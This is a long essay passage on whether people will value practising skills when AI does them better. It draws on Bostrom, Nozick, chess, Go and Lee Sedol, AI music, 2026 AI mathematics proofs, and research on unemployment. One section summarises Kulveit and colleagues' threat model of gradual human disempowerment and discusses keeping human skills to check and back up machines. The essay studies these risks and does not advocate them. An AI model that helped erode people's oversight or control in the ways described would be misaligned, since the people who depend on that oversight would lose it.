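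Students have a different consolation, because skills would be hard to install directly in the brain. Bostrom told Bi that a machine would have to read the current state of billions or trillions of connections in the brain and work out what they encode. It would then have to decide how to add French without damaging anything else or changing the person too much, and physically alter the connections. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this. Until then, he said, the best way to learn is still the traditional one of reading, thinking, talking and working on oneself.

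### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Bostrom compares the necessities of life to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to the soft parts inside. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a transcript of his conversation with Greenberg, he asks what else might give people shape. He starts with pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but possibly the most important item. He then adds something to take pleasure in, such as beauty or an understanding of the truth, followed by artificial purposes, such as trying to win at golf.

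Some people would find such purposes fake. Bostrom suggests that other people can supply more natural ones. If a man cares about a friend who wants him to do something himself, he has a real reason to do it rather than send a robot. Traditions can also provide such reasons. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values" that urgent needs now obscure, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape.

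The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, treats these proposals as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to artificial bliss could spend her days on great art. She might run out of art, but Bostrom points out that her 162,330th cup of tea might be as good as one she drank a century earlier. Alexander finds the answers less convincing as the standards get stricter. For example, one person could pledge to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber would be rescuing someone from misery. He calls such solutions "a little gimmicky".

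A grandmother who already hopes that her family will go on singing her songs gives them a real purpose, and only they can fulfil it. But they would still have little reason to practise, because in a world where machines do the useful work they could acquire the songs overnight. They would need to learn the songs by practising only if that were part of the tradition.

Bostrom also considers whether lives without useful effort would be meaningful. Hammerton explains that such lives would lack something on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, because a meaningful life has to produce value in the world. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be virtuous and to love and appreciate the good things around us, and he develops a theory on which people can find meaning this way without producing anything. If he is right, a music lover who never touches an instrument can have as meaningful a life as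 a pianist. People in Utopia could then live meaningfully without learning skills, which is most of the sceptic's case.

Hammerton enjoys the book but thinks it leaves important work undone. Bostrom says wonderful experiences could make up for a lack of meaning but does not explain how to weigh one against the other, and he does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Hammerton also complains that Bostrom starts by giving good reasons for thinking about such a distant world but never returns to them. He is more persuaded by the chapter on the post-work world. In that chapter, Bostrom recommends a leisure culture that would educate people for hobbies, conversation, sport and the arts, so people who followed his advice would still have to practise.

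### Sport when computers can predict the result

Alexander doubts that artificial purposes would survive in such an advanced world. Weightlifters' results depend on their bodies and their training, and he thinks the sport stays exciting because nobody fully understands either. If scientists did, a beginner could enter her genes and training plan into a computer and find out exactly how much she would be lifting in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect plan most faithfully, and one of them might lose the gold medal because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral. Gusts of wind would still affect a football match, so the computer could only give the odds.

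Perfect prediction would spoil sport for spectators more than for most players. Someone who runs the same ten kilometres every Sunday can already guess her time to within a minute or so, and she still has to run. A computer's prediction that a beginner could play the nocturne by 4 June, if she practised every day, might encourage her. A prediction that she would give up in March would be much worse.

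Alexander's other worry is harder to answer. If athletes can choose their bodies, the richest may buy the best one, and officials will struggle to decide which advantages are unfair. Sailors solve a similar problem by racing in identical boats, and future athletes might agree to compete in identical bodies. They would also need to agree on many other rules, including which mental enhancements to forbid.

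Alexander's favorite idea, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to have zones where the machines don't operate. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would be in real danger. Having a rescue service would remove the risk she came for, but it would be cruel to leave her there if she changed her mind and shouted for help. People who want the stakes of life before automation may find that they want them only up to a point.

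### Lederman on grief

Since ChatGPT appeared, Lederman has had fits of dread about automation roughly once a week. He grew up thinking that one of the best things a person could do was discover something, and discoveries run out. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he was devastated to find that Roald Amundsen had arrived a month earlier. If machines make all the remaining discoveries first, nobody can live the life Lederman hoped for as a child.

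Lederman has nevertheless concluded that discovery does not matter in itself. If we learned that aliens had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, he argues, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he still saved all those people. He thinks a discovery matters for what it brings about, including the understanding and joy it gives the discoverer. The example shows that being first in the universe is unimportant, but it leaves open whether working something out matters, since Fleming couldn't have looked up the aliens' answer. A scientist in an automated world could look up the answer, and that may be what bothers her.

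Service is a more serious loss. Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that a world without needed work would lack that good. He thinks other goods could make up for this, because many jobs are miserable and love, friendship and new works of art matter more than work does. He also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of disease because it leaves you nobody to cure.

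Lederman doesn't think people would be left with only invented projects. Each person would still have the task of making herself who she is, with her own kind of patience, humour, hobbies and taste, and no machine can do that for her. A reader, Jason Polak, objected that becoming yourself requires real objectives. Lederman replied that he climbs rocks, not especially well, and reads novels though he will never write one, and that both are part of who he is. A mediocre pianist could likewise say that playing is one of the things that make her the person she wants to be, even though she isn't supplying the world with music.

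If machines could edit people's characters on request, self-fashioning would be less secure than Lederman suggests. People would still have to choose what to become, but they might choose as quickly as they choose a coat. His case is stronger in a post-work world where people become patient mostly by acting patiently.

None of this cured Lederman's dread, so he looks for a better explanation of it. In Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his in-laws live, local dialects have separate words for chestnuts boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled with seasoning. Every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures has a name. Young people drive up too fast to use the names, and the dialects are dying. The old people grieve for this, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when they were less sure of a meal. Lederman thinks he feels the same kind of grief about work. He sympathises with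 Lee Sedol's decision to retire from Go after losing to AlphaGo (which Lederman mistakenly calls AlphaZero). He suspects that he and Lee both hold outdated values that a later generation will rightly revise.

Grief alone doesn't show whether he is right, because people grieve both for things the world is better without and for things that made it better. Lederman needs his separate arguments about discovery and service to show that this loss is of the first kind. But his account does explain why someone who has practiced a skill for thirty years may be a poor judge of whether her grandchildren will miss it.

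### The feeling of playing and playing

Suppose an electronic piano corrects a beginner's wrong notes without her knowing. She hears herself improve, credits her practice and grows more confident. She would score very high if a psychologist asked about her sense of agency, even though she can't play a piano that doesn't correct her.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is an extreme version of this piano. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he predicted that most people would refuse to connect to it because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody on the machine is neither brave nor musical. Nozick then imagined a transformation machine, which would make people into whatever kind of person they wished to be, and a result machine, which would produce whatever result they wanted in the world. The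 three machines separate the experience, personal qualities and results that a pianist normally gets together.

| Imaginary machine | What a beginner would get | What she would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | The feeling of learning and playing a nocturne | The learning, the ability and the playing |
| Result machine | A nocturne sounding in the room | Any part in making the sound |
| Transformation machine | The ability to play it | Having learned it |

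A person changed by the transformation machine would really be playing the piano. She would choose the tempo, move her own fingers and make her own mistakes. People in a post-instrumental world could therefore have real agency at the piano without having practised, which is a problem for anyone who defends practice only for the agency it brings. These players would still lack the achievement of having learned to play.

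Some of the reluctance to enter the experience machine may be status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, and then asking whether they would like to return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half preferred to stay, far more than one would expect if people valued reality above everything else. But about half were willing to leave everyone they knew for a life they knew nothing about, which status quo bias can't explain.

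### Backup, judgement and power

In a post-work world, people also have practical reasons to keep some skills at which machines are better. These reasons mostly disappear in Bostrom's Utopia, where by assumption the machines work and people are safe.

The most obvious reason to keep a skill is that machines fail. Yao thinks people can safely hand over a task only if they have something else to fall back on when relying on the machine becomes dangerous, and warns that each success makes this harder by removing another occasion to practise. A surgeon who last operated without a robot ten years ago is a poor backup. A second machine is often a better one, which is why hospitals keep generators for power cuts. Skilled people are most useful when the same fault, power cut or cyberattack stops all the machines at once, and they help only if the job is slow and simple enough for them to take over.

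Somebody also has to judge what the machines produce. Yao's example is a doctor who no longer calculates risk scores by hand but has to notice when one makes no medical sense. Software can do much of this checking. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of an AI's proof, though a mathematician still has to make sure it proves the theorem she meant. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) adds that a machine might prove something by working through a huge number of cases and leave people with little idea why it is true.

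People would still have to decide what flawless machines should do. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once somebody has set the goal. A city could ask it to speed up traffic or to protect pedestrians, but the residents would have to choose between these goals and find out what they were giving up. They would need some skill at asking for reasons and arguing, but not at traffic engineering.

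Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because firms need workers and states need the taxes that workers pay. People also steer these institutions deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy. If a state got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their civilisation in this way even if no machine rebelled.

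They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing a human skill because they expect a machine to take it over. A student who expects AI to replace translators doesn't study translation, so employers run short of translators and buy the AI sooner. People could lose a skill this way before any machine is good enough to replace it.

Practising a skill may not protect anybody's power. Workers have had influence because employers needed them, and an employer with a better machine doesn't need a translator, however fluent she is. If people keep control, it will be by other means, such as laws, ownership and political organisation, and the skills that matter are the ones these require. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues underrate such means because they describe a society sliding towards disaster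 almost without opposition, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people are about to lose the strikes and tax revenue that gave earlier resistance its force. Either way, people who can't follow an argument about AI policy are less able to resist.

None of these reasons requires everyone to be good at everything. Yao says no society could demand that, but also that a handful of experts is not enough if no one else can question a decision. The table is a rough estimate of who would need which skills.

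| Purpose | Examples of skills | Who would need them |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Operating without a robot, restarting a power grid by hand | Small teams in every region, with regular practice |
| Judging results | Enough medicine, law or engineering to spot a bad answer | Most people who approve machines' work, and some independent critics |
| Keeping a say | Reading, basic arithmetic, weighing evidence, arguing, organising | Nearly everyone |

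The small teams would need several people for each post. A week has 168 hours, so a hospital that always wanted one surgeon on duty who could operate without a robot would need about five of them working 35 hours each, plus people to train their successors. Still, these teams would be a tiny part of the population, and schools already teach the skills that nearly everyone would need.

A country could meet all these needs without any pianists. Yao thinks people learn to listen, object and take responsibility by doing things together, and gives making a song as one example. But the evidence that music lessons improve anything far removed from music is weak, so we shouldn't rely on singing in a choir to make people better jurors.

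## Chess, Go, music and mathematics once machines do them better

A country could have many pianists even if it needed none for practical purposes. The prediction that nobody will bother with a skill once a machine is better at it can now be checked against several cases. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for almost thirty years, Go players for ten, and mathematicians for only a few months.

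### Chess since 1997

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. Today a free program on a phone would beat any grandmaster. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are dormant, but the site had more than ten million active users on a single day in January 2023. Lockdowns, online play and the Netflix drama *The Queen's Gambit* explain much of the boom, so the growth can't be credited to chess programs. Still, millions of people took up chess knowing that they would never play it as well as their phones.

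Chess engines changed how people train. In 1985, a club player who lost a game needed a stronger player to tell her where she went wrong. Now she can use an engine to find her mistakes within seconds. Professionals use engines to prepare their openings, often twenty moves deep, and have also adopted ideas from them. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, often pushed a rook's pawn far up the board to restrict the opponent's king, and Magnus Carlsen and other leading players began doing the same.

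Some parts of chess did not survive, including the overnight adjournment of long games. Players and their helpers used to analyse the position until morning. Once the helpers had computers, the analysis became a contest between computers, and organisers switched to finishing games in one session. The last world championship match with adjournments took place in 1996, a year before Kasparov lost.

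Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move, has fared worse. Its international federation lets players consult engines, and at the top level almost every game now ends in a draw. Kasparov had hoped for something better from partnerships between people and machines, and in 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, each with a computer beside him. For some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but engines have improved so much that the human partner now adds very little.

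To keep engines out of ordinary chess, organisers search competitors for hidden devices, and websites close accounts whose moves look too much like an engine's. Carlsen has promoted a version that Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on openings they memorised at home. Players have added this rule to restore a difficulty that engines had removed, as Suits would have expected.

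### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee Sedol turned professional at twelve and won fourteen major international Go titles, according to the Korea Herald's *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026). In March 2016 he played five games against AlphaGo and lost four. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the most famous moment, the program's 37th move in the second game. A network within AlphaGo, trained on about 30 million moves by strong human players, estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at one in 10,000. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying. He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move had changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

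Lee Sedol retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency he had realised that he would not be at the top even if he became the best human player, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He played down his one victory over AlphaGo, attributing it to a bug. AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring. He was 36, which is old for a leading Go player, and he had been in a dispute with the Korean Go association over membership fees.

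Lee Sedol's later explanations were less about rank than his first. In 2024 he said that he could no longer enjoy playing, and that people's awe for creativity and originality had largely gone (asiae.co.kr's *Lee Sedol*). In another interview that year, he said that playing AlphaGo had felt like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, because the program had no sense of the rhythm of a game (*It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*).

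The fullest account of Lee Sedol's view is in Yeon Ji-an's interview for the Korean newspaper Financial News, *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (2026). Lee said that he had learned Go as an art, which ought to have no correct answers, and that players now study with the answer sheet in front of them. He had wanted to advance the game and inspire others by showing them a direction. He couldn't do that if his job was to understand a machine and follow it, so the work lost its meaning for him. He would still accept the 2016 match against AlphaGo if he could go back, and considers it an honour to have been the first.

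Lee calls himself, with a laugh, the first person to lose his job to AI. He has since lectured, designed board games and appeared on television, and says he is still looking for his main occupation. This autumn he stars in a five-part series called *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he washes skyscraper windows and delivers yogurt drinks, jobs that AI can't yet do.

### How the other professionals responded

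Most professionals carried on, and they got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, choose its own move and estimate each side's chances. They then scored the human move:

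quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If a Go player chose a move that gave her a 52 per cent chance of winning when KataGo's move would have given her 55, she scored 97, which is 100 minus the three-point difference. The average score hardly changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, this novel move came earlier in the game. Novel moves had been worse than other moves before AI, but the gap then almost closed. Their estimates are in percentage points of winning chance, relative to ordinary moves before AI, and adjust for differences between players and between stages of the game.

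| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Half a point or so per move sounds trivial, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves had also improved. So had moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, where a memorised sequence wouldn't help. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the pre-2016 records, human play after 2016 still looked more novel. Because the study compares periods, other changes around 2016 could have contributed, but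 it is hard to think of one that would end 66 flat years so abruptly.

This does not quite answer Lee's complaint about the answer sheet, because play can be better and also more alike. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that players have converged on fewer patterns. That need not contradict Shin and colleagues. A Go board has four corners, and players who choose from a short list of approved corner sequences can still combine them in an order that no earlier game followed.

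Cerioli and colleagues measured tension, their term for how far the fate of one group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly steady until about 2007, began to rise when Go programs first became reasonably strong, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved at once, as the programs do, but they make more mistakes as those fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low. So professionals are attempting a harder kind of Go than their predecessors did, and they still have more to practise.

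The benefits have been unequal. Lee says that AI widened the gap between the best professionals and the rest, because the best make better use of it (Seoul Shinmun's report of his tenth-anniversary lecture, 2026). The pupils in Sierra Leone who were already good at mathematics likewise gained most from their AI tutor. Lee told another Korean conference (Jang Min-kwon, 2026) that the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, now the top-ranked player, was like that between heaven and earth. Shin lost to KataGo in July 2026, in the first game of a three-game match (Lee Bok-jin, 2026). He keeps playing although machines play better than he does, which was Lee's reason for quitting.

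### Music after recordings and after Suno

John Philip Sousa, the American composer of marches, warned in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906) that phonographs and player pianos would eliminate amateur musicians and leave only machines and professionals. He was partly right. Americans bought about 364,000 pianos in 1909, but in recent years they have bought only roughly 30,000 new acoustic pianos a year, although the population has more than tripled. Electronic keyboards make up much of the difference, but most families that only wanted music in the home no longer needed a piano.

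Plenty of people kept playing for other reasons. Fender, which makes guitars and so has an interest in the answer, estimated in 2021 that 16 million Americans had taken up the guitar within two years. This is evidence that people go on learning instruments when they can hear better players for free. But the estimate predates the song generator Suno, so it can't show how people will respond to software that also composes.

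What people listen to is easier to track. The streaming service Deezer (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent, mostly from bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If a similar proportion still holds, AI tracks make up well under one per cent of real listening. But Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which makes them hard to come across, and most new songs by human beginners go unheard too.

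Listeners who avoid AI music may be reacting to its source rather than its sound. In a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos ran for Deezer in 2025, 97 per cent failed to tell AI songs from human ones. To separate the two factors, Daniel Shank and colleagues played everyone the same music in *AI Composer Bias* (2023) and changed only what they said about it. People liked classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them. The label made no difference with electronic music, perhaps because listeners already half expect a machine to be involved.

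People show a similar bias when judging pictures. For *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings and randomly labelled half of them as human work. People rated the paintings labelled as human as more likeable, beautiful, profound and valuable.

Musicians can take some comfort from this, but not much. A preference that depends on a label helps them only where listeners read the label and trust it, and people rarely ask who wrote the music in a supermarket or lift. These experiments also measure how people rate a stranger's work, so they don't cover audiences who already know the performer, such as grandparents at a recital.

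### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians have had much less time to adjust. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released solutions to, or progress on, 372 more problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks this may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move.

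Some mathematicians felt that their work had lost its point, or feared that it would. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma, a small result needed to prove a larger one. When ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, the student wondered what the point of it all was. The piece also mentions a postdoctoral researcher who was thinking of leaving. After the October release, the website Proofs and Prompts collected short responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Nicholas Williams wrote that solving problems would no longer distinguish a mathematician, and that "this feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Henry Bradford was more worried about the young. He feared that bright people would no longer have a reason to put in the years of effort it takes to become good enough to contribute. Klainerman reports that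 many young researchers are already asking whether a mathematical career makes sense.

Some mathematicians have rejected AI. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to work for commercial AI companies or publish AI-written text, and those in its AI-free caucus also promise not to use AI in their research (Association for Human Mathematics, *Members*). The association had 808 members in early October, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008, with 654 in the caucus (Actu Alt Plus, *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI*, 2026). Peter Scholze, one of its best-known members and a winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, has said that he won't use AI and will "die on that hill". In September, 25 winners of the medal signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett,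 *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

The association also complained about the October release, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this complaint is untenable, arguing in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve and that protecting mathematicians' fun or careers is not a public interest. Henry Wilton, on Proofs and Prompts, makes the opposing case better than the association did. He says mathematicians accumulated their open problems over decades or centuries and used them as long-term goals and a measure of progress. Someone who solves them all at once uses up something the community relied on, even if every solution is welcome.

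Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her, and a proof was among the October results. Their nine-year-old son told her that she had been "cooked". She spent that evening reading the proof, which she found horribly written and full of alien constructions. She used an AI to make sense of it and still suspected there might be a more natural proof. She could imagine a future that was "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" that AI could help to check. In November, another problem she had worked on for about two years was solved. The three researchers who published the solution wrote that AI had produced the main ideas with very little help, and that they had then verified and simplified them (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

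Some people have since tried to understand what the machines proved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up some 17 million lines of code that a computer has checked and no human has read through. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people can't understand shouldn't count as a proof. That is a dispute about the word "proof", since people can rely on the theorem without understanding the code. But they are right that a mathematician who wanted to know why the hypothesis holds still doesn't know.

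In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, makes a careful case for valuing this work. He argues that solving problems was always a proxy for several goals that used to advance together. Somebody has to find a proof, check it, explain it, get other people to absorb it and rewrite it for textbooks. AI greatly speeds up the first two stages, so proofs will pile up at the later ones. Tao thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digesting results, and he considers the textbook stage the most valuable. He recalls struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man, filling the margins with frustrated notes, and coming to understand how Bourgain thought.

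The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the measure of success was whether people understood mathematics better, which counts against the charge that Tao changed the standard only after machines met the old one. Xena also notes that experts have long known that prize-winning theorems bring new understanding. Aaronson raises a harder objection. He sees human understanding as useful because people could apply the new ideas, but adds that the understanding and applying could be left to AI as well. If machines do both better, people would have to want understanding for its own sake. Tao's last two stages would still remain, because nobody can understand something on another person's behalf, but taxpayers might be less willing to fund them.

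### Programmers

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), and the company's engineers increasingly direct and review its work instead of typing code themselves. Programmers had started to divide over this change before the year began. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in January that programming with AI agents had become more fun for him because the drudgery had gone, though he noticed he was getting worse at writing code by hand. He expected the change to separate engineers who mainly liked coding from those who mainly liked building things.

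People who like coding still have somewhere to do it. Every December Eric Wastl publishes Advent of Code, a series of programming puzzles that anyone can try. By 2024 some entrants were using AI to reach the top of its worldwide ranking within seconds. Wastl asks people not to use AI this way, and on his site he compares it to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf. In 2025 he abolished the ranking, mainly because it was causing stress and bad behaviour. Plenty of people still did the puzzles.

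### What keeps people at it

Competition between people explains much of why chess and Go have survived. Tournaments test which player is better, and engines don't change that as long as players can't use them during games, just as cars didn't end running races. The same is true of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers compete to solve problems whose answers the examiners already know. Research mathematicians are trying to find out what is true, so they can't protect their work by excluding machines.

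Audiences matter mostly to professionals. Chess engines play far better than Carlsen, and engine tournaments are free to watch, yet only a small group of enthusiasts follows them. Spectators want to see someone who might crack under pressure. But hardly any of the millions of people who play chess online have an audience, so they can't be playing for one.

Similarly, the best player in a chess club keeps her status there even when every member has a phone that can play better than she does. Lee had more to lose, as did the mathematicians who hoped to be the first to prove a great theorem. Lederman grieves for that kind of loss.

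The clearest evidence that people value the activity itself comes from those who have neither an opponent nor an audience, such as people who solve chess problems on the train or do Advent of Code without a ranking. The answers already exist, but they would rather not see them. Moshkovitz's wish for a more natural proof is similar, although as a professional she also has colleagues who would be glad to read it.

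### Why chess may mislead

A chess move has no use outside the game, so people had other reasons to play, and they kept those reasons after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Most work is done because someone else needs the result. A patient wants a correct diagnosis and a shipping company wants its accounts to balance, and neither cares much whether the person doing the work found the challenge satisfying. When a machine supplies the product for less money, customers switch to it, and the people who did the work for the customers' sake lose both their wages and their reason for doing it.

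Looking only at chess, running and the guitar leaves out the skills that didn't survive. Correspondence chess is a better model for useful work, since its players may use whatever produces the best move, and the human contribution has nearly vanished. The piano in the parlour is also a better model, and the slide rule is better still. Engineers used slide rules every day until pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s, and within a few years manufacturers had stopped making them. A few people collect slide rules, but there was no boom in using them.

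Participation is also a poor measure of value. It does refute the prediction that people stop as soon as a machine surpasses them. But people fill casinos too, and a man who starts another game at two in the morning to win back rating points counts as an active player, as does a woman who plays because she finds the game beautiful. Low participation doesn't show that an activity lacks value either. Someone who learns a long poem by heart gains no less from it if her neighbours don't learn it too.

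## How people live when they do not have to work

Most people who play chess online or teach themselves the guitar fit it around a job or their studies. This shows that people will practise something difficult in their spare time, but not what they would do if all their time were free. Nobody has yet lived in a post-work world, so the nearest evidence comes from people who stopped working, or worked less, because they lost a job, won a lottery, received cash in a trial or retired.

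### Keynes on the use of leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off within a century. The struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over, and people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought they would want to keep that much work because "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented".

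Keynes dreaded what people would do with their free time. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", which he thought he already saw among the wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend and could find nothing more amusing to do. He also quoted a cleaning woman's epitaph for herself, in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others sing in heaven. He remarked that life would be tolerable only for those who sang, "and how few of us can sing!" If he was right, people have a greater need for skills such as singing once they stop working.

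Keynes's main evidence was the rich, whom he called an "advance guard" for everyone else. He thought most of them had "failed disastrously", but he gave no figures, and he was complaining only about rich people without "associations or duties or ties". Charles Darwin also lived on family money, and he spent eight years studying barnacles. Neither Darwin nor the idle heirs Keynes had in mind were representative.

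Developed countries became about as rich as Keynes expected, yet most people with jobs still work about 40 hours a week, according to Project Syndicate (2014). One possible reason, which Keynes himself mentioned, is that some people want to be better off than their neighbours, and economic growth can't satisfy everyone who wants that. Another is that people get things from a job that they can't buy with the pay.

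### What a job supplies besides pay

The psychologist Marie Jahoda worked with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel to study Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. The villagers had plenty of time to read, and the library stopped charging for loans, but borrowing fell by about half. Many of the men could barely say how they had spent the day.

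Jahoda later argued that besides its obvious function, pay, a job has five that people rarely think about. It gives the day and the week a timetable, brings people into regular contact with others outside the family, lets them contribute to a purpose larger than their own, gives them a recognised position, and makes them get up and do something. She believed that people need all five to stay mentally healthy, and that hobbies and voluntary work can supply some of them but seldom enough. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes her as writing that unemployed people "do not enjoy their 'leisure'".

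*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested her theory by combining 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people scored below employed people, in standard deviations. The last column shows how strongly each item predicted mental health with the other five held constant.

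| What a job supplies | Shortfall among unemployed people | Shortfall among retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | No clear shortfall | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear shortfall | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Together the six items accounted for 19 per cent of the differences in mental health. Retired people were furthest behind in company and activity, which predicted mental health least, so they may be happier than those gaps suggest. They are also older, and illness or bereavement probably explains part of both gaps.

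The figures for status are the most relevant to a post-work world. Unemployed people's status was almost a standard deviation below that of employed people, while retired people's was only slightly below. Neither group has a job, so the lack of one can't explain the difference. People expect a seventy-year-old to have stopped working and a forty-year-old to be looking for work. If nobody had a job, a forty-year-old might have no more reason to be ashamed than a pensioner has now.

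### Separating the work from the money

In an earlier paper, *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009), two of the same researchers, Paul and Moser, combined 237 studies that compared people at a single time and 87 that followed people over time. The average unemployed person was more distressed than about 70 per cent of people with jobs. About 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of employed people. Poor mental health can also cause people to lose their jobs, but Paul and Moser found that this effect was weak.

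Unemployment did more harm in countries with unequal incomes or weak protection for people without work, which suggests that part of the problem is money. We can't learn much about how people would live on a secure income from people who have lost their wages and can't pay the rent.

A woman in Marienthal said she missed more about the factory than her wages. Shut up at home by herself, she said, "one isn't really alive." Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) quote her in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, which tests the idea in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs. Refugees in the camps often asked for *haather kaaj*, something to keep their hands occupied.

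The researchers randomly assigned the refugees to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a part-time job that paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. A second group received the same 450 taka just for answering a short weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka for the survey.

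Hussam and colleagues combined several measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. The workers finished 0.21 units above the control group. People who received the same money without the job finished only 0.06 above it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers offered the workers another week, about 70 per cent were willing to do it without pay. More than half of the workers preferred the unpaid job to receiving 200 taka for answering a survey.

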